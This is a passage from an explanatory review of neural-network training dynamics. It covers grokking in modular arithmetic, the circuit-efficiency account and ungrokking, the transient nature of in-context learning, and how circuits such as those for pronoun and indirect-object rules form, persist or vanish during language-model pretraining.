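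The network got almost perfect accuracy within 1,000 steps on the half of the equations it was trained on. On the other half, its accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on these unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so an engineer watching the usual curves would probably have stopped the run early.

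The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of all equations, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly vanished. On a few tasks, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training equations but did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of all equations. Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training recipe, although the million-step run did not use it.

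### What happened inside the network

The accuracy curves did not show whether the rule appeared suddenly or developed gradually. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered this question for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with strong weight decay, and worked out from the final weights how it added.

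The network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It then gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score close to

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. For the right answer every cosine is 1. A single k would separate neighbouring answers poorly: with k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

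Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

They could then measure two losses at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies left in the output, and it shows how well the general circuit works by itself. The excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it shows how well the network can still do by memorisation.

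The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 passes, without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, neither the training loss nor the test loss changed much, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network increasingly relied on the general circuit for examples it already got right. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. *ExPLAIND* (2025) reports a much quicker case in a similar transformer, which reached almost perfect training accuracy around step 800 and perfect test accuracy at step 1,939.

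In a behavioural test at pass 9,000, the network would have appeared only to have memorised its training data. Measuring the restricted loss would have revealed the circuit that was about to replace memorisation, but Nanda and colleagues could define this loss only because they already knew the finished algorithm.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the replacement. They distinguish two families of circuits that both answer the training examples correctly: memorising circuits, which store the answers, and general circuits, which compute them. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logit it produces per unit of weight norm, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training lowers a combined loss,

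$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{log}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

in which the first term is the log loss on the training examples, P is the norm of the network's weights and α is the strength of weight decay.

A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its log loss by making its logits larger, which requires larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the two effects balance. An efficient circuit produces larger logits than an inefficient one with the same weight norm, so it settles at a higher strength. When a network contains both, gradient descent can lower the sum of the log loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit while the inefficient one shrinks.

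Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that this is enough to produce grokking. The simulation replaces the circuits with two fixed tables that each pick one of 113 answers. Both tables are right on the training examples, but on test examples only the general table is right, and the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence. Gradient descent learns only the strength w of each table. A table of strength w needs a norm of P·w^(1/κ), with P = 1 for the general table and P = 2 for the memorising one. The exponent represents the effect of depth, because multiplying all the weights in κ layers by c multiplies their output by c^κ. The simulation sets κ to 1.2.

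The simulation makes the general table slow to learn by representing each strength as a product of two factors. One factor starts at zero, and the other starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the general one. Since each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, each strength at first grows in proportion to the square of its nonzero factor, so the general table grows 40,000 times more slowly.

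We can calculate from these settings where training should end. With the memorising table alone, the combined loss is lowest at a logit of about 7.4, where the norm is 10.6 and the training log loss is 0.065 nats. With both tables, it is lowest at a total logit of about 8.8, eight ninths of which comes from the general table. The norm is then 5.9 and the training log loss is 0.017 nats, while the log loss on test examples falls from about 7.5 to 0.04. Adding the general table therefore improves both terms of the combined loss on the training data alone, even though the memorising table already got every training answer right.

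In the simulated run, the general table was growing noticeably by about step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising one. When both tables started equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the general table needed a norm of 4 instead of 1, it never grew, and the test loss stayed high. Its correct answers on new examples gave it no advantage because the training loss did not include them. Grokking therefore needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

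The low value of κ makes the replacement easier than it might be in a deep network. If κ is above 2, a network with no trace of the general circuit faces the kind of barrier that trapped Ersoy and Wiesner's three-layer networks, so they explain grokking as an escape driven by noise. Ordinary networks may get past this barrier because their random initial weights usually contain faint traces of many circuits.

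Weight decay is also a weakness in the account, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues grokked without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits, adding a weaker effect to that of weight decay, which would explain why reducing weight decay slows grokking but does not always stop it. Grokking did stop in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues when they removed weight decay and used no other regularisation. The explanation has held up well enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, still presents it, mainly because of what it predicted about smaller datasets.

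### Reversing the outcome with less data

A general circuit needs no changes when the training set grows, so its efficiency should stay the same. A memorising circuit has to store each new example and should become less efficient. Below some critical dataset size, memorising is the more efficient method.

Varma and colleagues tested both halves of this argument on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks did need a larger norm to produce the same logit. In networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit, the norm did not depend on the size of the dataset. Efficiency varied considerably between seeds for both kinds of network, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the general circuit.

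The theory predicts that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a dataset below the critical size, because the general circuit then needs larger weights than memorising does. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued with a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The change from strong to near-zero accuracy was sharp, and the subset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as predicted. Many of nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results.

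In the second stage, the networks lost the general circuit even though it answered every remaining example correctly, because the smaller dataset had made another circuit more efficient. They trained on no new material, unlike in the common case where networks forget old skills while learning from new data. Forming first gave the general circuit no lasting protection. Dong's transformers also lost a circuit when the data that supported it became scarce, and the same could happen naturally within a single pretraining run.

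Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. To look for this semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six ended at middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy temporarily. One network that trained on 1,532 sums reached 55% accuracy after 8 million passes, remained there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had developed an even more efficient version of the general circuit. If training had stopped after 15 million passes, the mixture would have looked like the final state.

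### What the route leaves behind

Ungrokking seems to support Hebbar and Hubinger's view that general machinery replacing early circuits would be devastating for path dependence, but the same experiments also suggest that a network's history matters. Networks that had previously generalised reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training sums, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000. If the dataset alone determined the outcome, both would need about the same number. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

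They also compared training loss at small dataset sizes. In every run, the networks that started from a general solution ended with lower loss than those that started from random weights. The randomly started networks were therefore still in worse solutions when training stopped. Because training converges extremely slowly at these sizes, the experiment cannot show whether they would have stayed there permanently.

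The seed also affects the general circuit itself. According to Varma and colleagues, a network typically ends up using the frequencies that happened to be strongest in its random initial weights. One can therefore predict that a network will learn to add by angles, but predicting which frequencies it will use requires looking at those weights. Some sets of frequencies may also be more efficient than others.

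A more direct test is to have networks learn the same task by both routes. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) kept the data, architecture and weight decay fixed and changed only the size of the random initial weights. Large initial weights made the networks memorise first and generalise late. With small initial weights, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, which they call steady learning.

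One task was addition modulo 113. Most neurons specialised in a single frequency, both in networks that grokked and in those that trained steadily. The grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the steadily trained ones 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means that a neuron uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally.

In the other task, from physics, the network had to classify a 16 × 16 grid of cells, each up or down, as coming from an ordered or a disordered state of a magnet. It could do this by counting how many neighbouring cells disagree (the energy) or, less reliably, by comparing the number of ups and downs (the magnetisation). Most networks learned to use the energy, whether they grokked or learned steadily. However, in three of the grokked seeds some neurons tracked the magnetisation instead, and none did after steady learning. One seed persistently failed to grok, so some of these networks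 may not have finished learning.

The networks differed more in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights of each finished network to zero and measured its accuracy. In modular addition, steadily trained networks tolerated much more of this pruning when their initial weights were smaller, while the grokked networks all tolerated about the same amount. With stronger weight decay, one group kept 95% accuracy with 5% of its weights, while networks whose initial weights had been twice as large needed about 32%.

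This advantage vanished when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the magnet task. In the most compressed networks, the division into frequencies had largely broken down, and increasing weight decay by a further 30% prevented learning altogether. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton on the same project, reported a third task, recognizing handwritten digits. The features matched there too, and across the three tasks the efficiency of their encoding differed by up to a factor of ten.

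So the route had little effect on the main features in these tasks but, under some settings, a large effect on how the weights encoded them. The account of a hidden, growing circuit also doesn't fit the magnet task well. During the long plateau before those networks generalised, their representation of the energy did not improve. The weights mostly shrank, and a checkpoint from the plateau would have contained no sign of the later solution.

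### Does it happen in language-model pretraining?

The grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times. A language model is trained mostly on fresh text, where memorizing a passage rarely helps on the next batch but learning a general rule does. The log loss therefore favours general rules in pretraining, even without weight decay.

Whether a network memorises first also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long each size took to generalise. Separately, they measured how long each size took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger networks did both faster, but the time to memorise fell more steeply with size. They predicted that consistent grokking would begin at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. Across ten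 moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

Networks with enough capacity to memorise their dataset often generalised without any delay instead of grokking, because they found the rule before they had memorised the examples. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store 0.785 bits per weight, so the training answers for modulus 113, which contain about 43,000 bits, would fit into roughly 55,000 weights. The fitted curves also implied that for moduli above about 168, where the training sets are larger, no size of network would grok in every seed. This was roughly right, with five exceptions at moduli between 173 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199.

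If anything like this holds for text, models should rarely memorise first. At 0.785 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 5.5 billion bits, or 0.0055 bits for each token of a trillion-token corpus. The 0.785 figure comes from tiny networks, but even at ten times that capacity, almost none of the corpus would fit. On passages that recur hundreds of times, however, a larger model should be more likely to memorise before it generalises.

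Circuit efficiency could still decide between two circuits that predict text equally well, if weight decay has enough time to act. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, which are ordinary values for a large model, AdamW would shrink a weight that receives no gradient to about 22% of its original size. A circuit that runs through two layers of such weights would keep about 5% of its output. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, the same shrinkage takes 1,500 steps. Weight decay in pretraining can therefore largely remove a circuit that becomes useless early in the run, but it leaves much of one that becomes useless late.

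In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in a real model. They used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each of four subjects (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry), they took 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 test questions. They counted a passage as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. Before scoring a checkpoint on the questions, they briefly trained it to follow instructions.

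They then grouped passages by when the model had memorised them and questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and paired similar groups. In the mathematics groups they show, accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages learned later. Meanwhile the routes that different passages took through the experts became more alike. Across checkpoints, the average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss correlated with it at −0.07 to 0.79.

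This is weak evidence of grokking. A low loss on a passage does not show that the model has memorised it, since, as Li and colleagues note, the loss can be low on text the model has not yet seen. Accuracy rises sharply within each group because they grouped together questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same time. With ten checkpoints at most, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The change in routing after the loss has levelled off is more interesting, because it shows that the model kept reorganising how it handles text on which its loss barely changed.

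Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, objected that the extra training before each test in the earlier study makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining, and that the study had no held-out set in the usual sense. They trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million weights, on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps, with no extra training before each test. They checked whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" against "Raymond is selling this sketches".

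To imitate a training and a test set, the researchers searched the web text for the phrase that decides each example, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". They counted examples whose phrase occurred word for word as exposed and the others as unexposed. Of 67 sets of sentence pairs, six met their conditions, which included enough exposed examples and a measurable rise in accuracy. In five of these six, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on exposed examples than on unexposed ones. In each of the five sets, this lag was statistically significant in at least two seeds when compared with the lags from random divisions of the same examples into groups of the same sizes.

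The lag has simpler explanations than grokking. As Muckatira and colleagues point out, a model that never saw "this sketch" has still seen many other nouns after "this". Phrases that occur in the text also tend to consist of more common words, which a model learns earlier, and the random divisions did not control for that. In addition, a phrase counted as exposed if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get the example right.

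More importantly, neither study shows that one circuit replaced another. A delay between success on familiar examples and success on new ones also arises if a single circuit gradually extends to rarer words, or if a general rule forms alongside stored phrases and both remain. Muckatira and colleagues found changes inside their models during the lag, such as a few attention heads attending more from the word that differs to the word that determines its form. But they did not identify a circuit for stored phrases or show that it later disappeared. That would require something like the excluded loss, which measures how well the model still does on familiar phrases at successive checkpoints when the general rule is switched off.

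There is also reason to expect stored phrases to remain, because they still lower the log loss after the model has learned a grammatical rule. In modular addition, a memorised answer is redundant once the network can compute it, so the weights that store it only add to the weight penalty. In natural text, however, grammar only narrows down the next word. A model that has also stored which nouns usually follow "this" predicts better than one that has learned only that the noun must be singular.

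## What language models keep and lose during pretraining

A model trained on natural text can also lose the general rule. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a transformer with 11.5 million weights on web text and repeatedly tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", for example, it should give "she" a higher probability than "he". By step 925 the model did so in 94% of cases. By step 3,500 it almost always preferred "he", and this continued until training ended at step 4,400.

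The data mixture stayed the same throughout, so the model kept seeing sentences in which "she" follows a girl's name. Weight decay was off, so it can't explain this loss, although it does explain ungrokking on a reduced dataset. Li and Sreedhar describe the loss as displacement, in which the model's general preference for "he", the more common pronoun in the corpus, grew until it outweighed the rule. The model remained correct on control sentences like "Tom cried because". A model that always prefers "he" would also pass this control, so the control doesn't show how much else the model still knew about such sentences.

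The test contained only 12 held-out sentences for this rule, but a larger set with new sentence patterns showed the same rise and fall. All three seeds lost the rule, ending at 0%, 17% and 17%, though it is less clear that they had settled at those values. One of the paper's tables classes all three runs as still changing when training stopped, while another counts them as displaced.

### The contrast margin

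To follow the competition between the two pronouns, Li and Sreedhar used a contrast margin, averaged over a fixed set P of prompts with girls' names:

$$\mathrm{CM}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big[\ln p(\text{she}|x)-\ln p(\text{he}|x)\big]$$

A positive margin means that the model favors "she", as the rule does. On TinyStories, a collection of simple artificial children's stories, the final margin averaged 3.68, which makes "she" about 40 times as likely as "he". On web text it averaged −0.52, which makes "he" about 1.7 times as likely as "she". Even when the rule was strongest in the web runs, "she" was only three to seven times as likely as "he".

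In two of the web runs, the margin crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. The third run's margin never became large enough to meet the conditions set in advance. Both crossings came before the learning rate began to fall at step 3,080, so the falling learning rate did not cause them. The close timing of the crossings and collapses is otherwise weak evidence. Accuracy counts how often "she" scores higher than "he", and the margin averages the size of the same difference, so the two would be expected to change at about the same time.

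Li and Sreedhar also looked inside the network to test whether the old rule was still there. At the end of the web runs, a simple classifier reading the network's last layer correctly identified whether the prompt had contained a girl's or a boy's name in only 56% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. In the TinyStories runs it reached 96%. They also copied the outputs of single components between checkpoints of the same run. No component from the rule's best checkpoint restored more than 38% of the lost margin in the final model, whereas one component from the final model was enough to reproduce at least half of the collapse in the earlier one. The rule had apparently broken down inside the network, rather than just being outweighed at the last step. However, the classifier had done little better than chance on web text even while the rule worked, so it may have missed part of the circuit.

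### How much evidence a rule needs

The pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories and in none of nine on web text. Limiting the amount of distinct training text changed how much the rule weakened but not whether it survived. Li and Sreedhar conclude that whether a rule survives depends on its support frequency, the number of cases per token in which the text follows the rule. In TinyStories, "she" appears within 16 tokens of a feminine cue about once every 600 tokens.

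The comparison between the two corpora is a weak basis for this law, since they differ in almost everything else. The planned count also failed on web text because the model's vocabulary split girls' names into pieces, so the count included none of them. A cruder count gave 4,547 cases for the rule and 9,908 for the competing pattern. When Li and Sreedhar used such ratios to predict which of several grammatical rules would do best, the correlation was 0.8 in one group of web runs and −0.5 in the other two. They can therefore conclude that a rule is at risk when examples supporting it are rare, but they can't say at what level of rarity the risk begins.

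Whether a model keeps the pronoun rule also depends on its size. The rule emerged early in all the public Pythia models and in OLMo-1B, an open model from another laboratory. The smaller Pythia models then lost it, with the largest drop in the smallest model, but there was no collapse in models with 410 million weights or more. This suggests that the rule and the general preference for "he" compete for limited capacity. The tests did not examine rarer rules, which larger models may still lose even if they keep this one.

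### Removing and restoring the evidence

Li and Sreedhar varied support within a single corpus by editing TinyStories and training new models on the edited versions. To weaken the rule that "an" replaces "a" before a vowel, they changed a random share of the correct cases of "an" to "a". The last column below, calculated from the ratio in the second, gives the probability that a perfect predictor of the edited text would assign to "an" before a vowel.

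| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Supporting cases per opposing case | Final accuracy | Probability of "an" in the edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% | 48% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% | 32% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy, which here measures agreement with English rather than with the edited text, fell steadily while the model's scores on unrelated rules hardly changed. Once opposing cases outnumber supporting ones, "a" is the better prediction, and a model that had learned the edited text perfectly would choose it every time. The experiment confirms that the model's use of the rule depends on the evidence, but in this case abandoning the rule directly lowers the log loss. Reversing pronouns after girls' names had a similar effect, with the margin falling from 3.68 to −2.99 when every case was reversed.

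In the opposite experiment, Li and Sreedhar added documents to the web corpus in which girls' names are followed by "she" and boys' names by "he". At the four doses they tried, no model recovered the rule while still answering correctly for boys. The best average margin was 0.16.

Li and Sreedhar give two figures for the maximum strength of these doses, 450 times the level that naturally sustains the rule in the abstract and 3 times in the main text. The smaller figure is the number of supporting cases per token relative to TinyStories. They do not explain the larger one, but it matches a comparison of the ratios of supporting to opposing cases. At the dose equal to TinyStories' density, the added names had 3,565 supporting cases for each opposing one, about 451 times the 7.91 for girls' names in TinyStories. By that measure, the largest dose was about 1,350 times the TinyStories level. The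 ratios are so high because the added documents contain almost no opposing cases.

Li and Sreedhar conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore. Their main experiments do not test whether this is hysteresis, because every model started from random weights and the altered text was spread evenly over its training. The two edits also used different names. The removal edit changed sentences about the names in the test, whereas the restoring documents used other names, so the models had to generalize the rule to the tested names. They may instead have learned something narrow about the added names.

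Li and Sreedhar came closer to testing the effect of training history in a follow-up that gave some models all the extra documents before step 2,400 and others the same dose after step 2,800. No model in either group both recovered the rule and passed the control. One early-dose model reached 100% accuracy while it was receiving the extra documents but began to lose the rule once they stopped, so learning the rule early did not preserve it. The early-dose models ended at 17%, 36% and 66% accuracy, somewhat above the models without extra documents. The early documents may have had a lasting effect, but with three seeds and 12 test sentences, the difference could be due to chance.

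The early rule was probably also the better predictor. In the unedited web text, the first "she" or "he" after one of the girls' names chosen for the restoring documents was "she" 63% of the time. A model with a margin of −0.52 gives "she" only 37% of the two pronouns' combined probability. If the 63% applies to the tested sentences, this adds about 0.13 nats of loss for every such pronoun. Such pronouns are rare, so improvements elsewhere can easily outweigh the increase and lower the total loss. Training can therefore discard an early structure even if it predicts better in its own contexts.

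### From examples in the prompt to memory

In-context learning, the ability to do a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, can also disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data where they could find the answer either by using the prompt or by remembering it from training. The networks first learned to use the prompt and later stopped doing so, while their training loss continued to fall.

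A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), identified what had changed inside a small network. The network had two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from one token to another. Each prompt showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a different drawing of one of them for the network to label. The network could copy the label from the prompt, and because each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, it could also memorize the labels.

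Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the network was relying on the prompt or on memory. If it relied on the prompt, it would give the swapped label, and if it relied on memory, it would give the old one. The network followed the prompt at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could use both methods, but it gradually shifted to memory. Even after the shift, it answered correctly only if the right label appeared somewhere in the prompt, though the label could be paired with either drawing.

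In the early method, heads in the first layer attach information about each drawing to the label after it. Heads in the second layer then attend to a label that follows a matching drawing and copy it. In the later method, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, and the second-layer heads attend to the label associated with the new drawing during training, which they still copy. Singh and colleagues confirmed that the second layer had survived the change by putting its final weights into earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints after the first phase of training, these hybrids behaved almost exactly like the originals. When they kept the first layer fixed from some checkpoint on, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

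Half of the old circuit became half of the new one, whereas in grokking on modular addition, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The final network may also preserve a trace of its earlier training, because a one-layer network can learn the later method, but the two-layer network still depended on both layers. Removing the first layer's contribution to how the second layer finds labels cut accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to what the second layer copies cut it to 59.3%. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, Singh and colleagues found that the two methods develop side by side and that the slower one helps the faster one to appear, so the later method may have depended on both layers from the start.

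The early method can also last. When the prompt included the exact drawing that the network had to label, rather than another drawing of the same character, memory no longer had an advantage and the network kept using the prompt.

### Loss against complexity

If remembering the answers gives a lower loss, it is not surprising that networks end up doing it. It is harder to explain why they learn the other method first. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that training trades off loss against complexity, and that this tradeoff changes as training goes on.

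Their transformers, which had 2.65 million weights, learned to predict the next output in a sequence from earlier input–output pairs. Each sequence used one task from a fixed set of M tasks. A task was a list of eight hidden coefficients that turned eight input numbers into one output, with some noise.

There are two good ways to do this. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients from the pairs in the prompt, with a slight pull towards zero, and works equally well for tasks outside the set. The other method calculates how well each of the M lists fits the pairs so far and averages the lists, giving more weight to those that fit better. After four pairs, ridge regression still has too few equations to determine eight coefficients, but a network that has stored the lists can often identify the one in use. The second method therefore gives a lower loss for any finite set.

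For intermediate values of M, the networks first came close to ridge regression, then moved towards the method that uses the known lists and got worse at tasks outside the set. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a study of similar tasks, measures how far a network's predictions are from each method's and dates the change to when the two distances are equal. It also reports that, for a given number of tasks, networks make this change if they train for long enough.

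Carroll and colleagues explain the order with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n data points, an observer who updates beliefs correctly favours the group of solutions with the lowest value of approximately

$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n$$

L is the average loss per data point, and λ measures complexity. A solution has a high λ if its weights must be set precisely, so that only a tiny region around it gives nearly the same loss. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore be favored at first, but a complex one with a lower loss is eventually favored as n grows.

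Suppose the complex solution has a λ higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.001 nats. The two solutions are equally favored when 0.001 × n equals 100 × ln n, at about 1.4 million data points. If the loss is only 0.0001 nats lower, that point comes at about 17 million, so the early solution lasts longer when the improvement is smaller.

This fits what happens when the set of tasks grows. With more lists, knowing them helps less, and the two methods make more similar predictions. Carroll and colleagues build on earlier work by Raventós and colleagues, in which networks trained on enough different tasks still behaved like ridge regression at the end of training, even though a lower-loss solution existed. The formula suggests that the networks needed more training, though they may also have lacked the capacity to store and search so many lists.

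Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their networks and report that the estimates support their explanation. However, the formula describes ideal Bayesian updating rather than gradient descent, and nobody knows exactly how many training steps correspond to one data point. The formula also cannot explain grokking by itself, because in grokking the solution that needs more weight norm comes first. Carroll and colleagues attribute to Chan and colleagues a rival account of in-context learning that doesn't involve complexity. On this account, using the prompt is more accurate for classes the network has rarely seen, and memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of each class.

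In all of these accounts, the early method disappears because another one predicts the training data better. The pronoun rule is harder to explain this way, because the later behaviour seems to predict worse wherever the two differ. The loss could still be explained if keeping the rule would have worsened a small network's other predictions by more than the rule improved its predictions of pronouns. The rule's survival in larger models supports this explanation.

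### An early mistake that later training corrects

Public language models also pass through stages that cannot be seen in their final behaviour. One such stage has been studied with a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name during training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the model with 160 million weights chose the correct name in only 32% of cases, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, and the lowest point averaged 28%.

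The dip occurs because the model learns two operations at different times. Some attention heads copy names from the prompt to the output, which favours the repeated name. In the finished model, another head lowers that name's score. At the lowest point of the dip, this suppressing head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name's second mention. A thousand steps later the figure was 85%, and the model was recovering. When Dahiya and Blondin copied only this head's final weights into the early checkpoint, they closed 35% of the gap between early and final performance. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the model with 410 million weights and 41% in the model with 1 billion.

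Training seems to have left the early tendency to copy in place and added something that outweighs it. In another test, Dahiya and Blondin scrambled the network's internal state at the first mention of the repeated name. This moved the scores towards the right answer by 2.15 at the lowest point and by 2.08 at the end of training, so information from that position was pushing the finished model towards the wrong name about as strongly as before. However, the test disturbs everything stored at that position, so it can't show that the same heads were responsible both times.

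Scrambling the second mention helped the early model but harmed the finished one, which uses that mention to recognise the name it should avoid. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo. The early stage is therefore highly predictable from other runs but a poor guide to the finished model, so Hebbar and Hubinger's two questions about prediction have different answers here.

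### The same circuit over a whole run

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) followed circuits much further, across about 4 trillion tokens of training in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.2 billion weights. Its training has a long main stage followed by annealing, a short stage on selected data in which the learning rate falls towards zero. At each of ten checkpoints, Li and Subramani scored all 272 of the model's components, which are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the layers between the attention layers), by their estimated effect on the right answer. The highest-scoring components for a prompt form that prompt's circuit, and the components that recur in nearly all of a task's prompt circuits form the task's circuit.

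They then switched off the task's circuit and compared the damage with that from switching off equally many random components of the same types:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random parts}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose an intact model is always right, but scores 80% with random parts removed and 20% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is then 60%. For indirect object identification, necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then fell to between 9% and 13% after annealing.

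Li and Subramani identified the circuit afresh at every checkpoint, so their measurements do not establish that a single circuit survived for 4 trillion tokens or that it then vanished. Steady necessity means that the model had some common set of important components at every checkpoint, but the set could have been different each time.

Their measure of "reuse" is the share of each prompt's circuit components that also belong to the task's circuit, averaged over all prompts. It measures how consistent the circuit is across prompts at a single checkpoint, not how much of it survives to the next, so it does not settle this either. For smaller circuits, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. On indirect object identification, it was 19% to 26% for most of the main stage and 7% after annealing.

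This drop could also explain the fall in necessity. If fewer components recur across prompts, the task's circuit is smaller, and switching it off does less damage even if the model still solves each prompt in much the same way. Accuracy on a multiple-choice task about colours rose from 38% to 98% during annealing, so the model clearly changed. It may have learned a new algorithm, or it may have spread the same one over components that vary more from prompt to prompt.

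Another problem is that circuits made of whole heads and blocks may not be specific to one task. In five other models, Li and Subramani found that switching off a task's circuit harmed that task only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off other tasks' circuits. They got more specific circuits by selecting individual neurons, but very few of those neurons recurred across prompts. A set of heads and blocks may therefore remain important throughout training because almost everything the model does depends on it.

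### Function, algorithm and components

A network can keep an ability while the algorithm behind it changes. It can also keep the same overall algorithm while individual components change, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports for indirect object identification across training and model sizes. The set of components usually stabilised once the ability had appeared, especially in larger models, but it could still shift considerably late in training. The dip that Dahiya and Blondin found does not contradict the algorithm's stability, because it comes before the mature algorithm has formed.

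*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a similar pattern for factual knowledge. Circuits for new facts form quickly, but their layout is rough and unstable at first. The layout then settles, and further training mostly refines the computation within it.

Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time and counted how often the model's most likely next token changed. They ranked the layers by this effect at five checkpoints, from about 10% of training to the end. Across 11 combinations of model and type of text, the median rank correlation was 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 between the first and last. The size of the effect changed less evenly across layers, with about a fifth of them accounting for a median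 of 65.5% of the total change between the first and last checkpoints.

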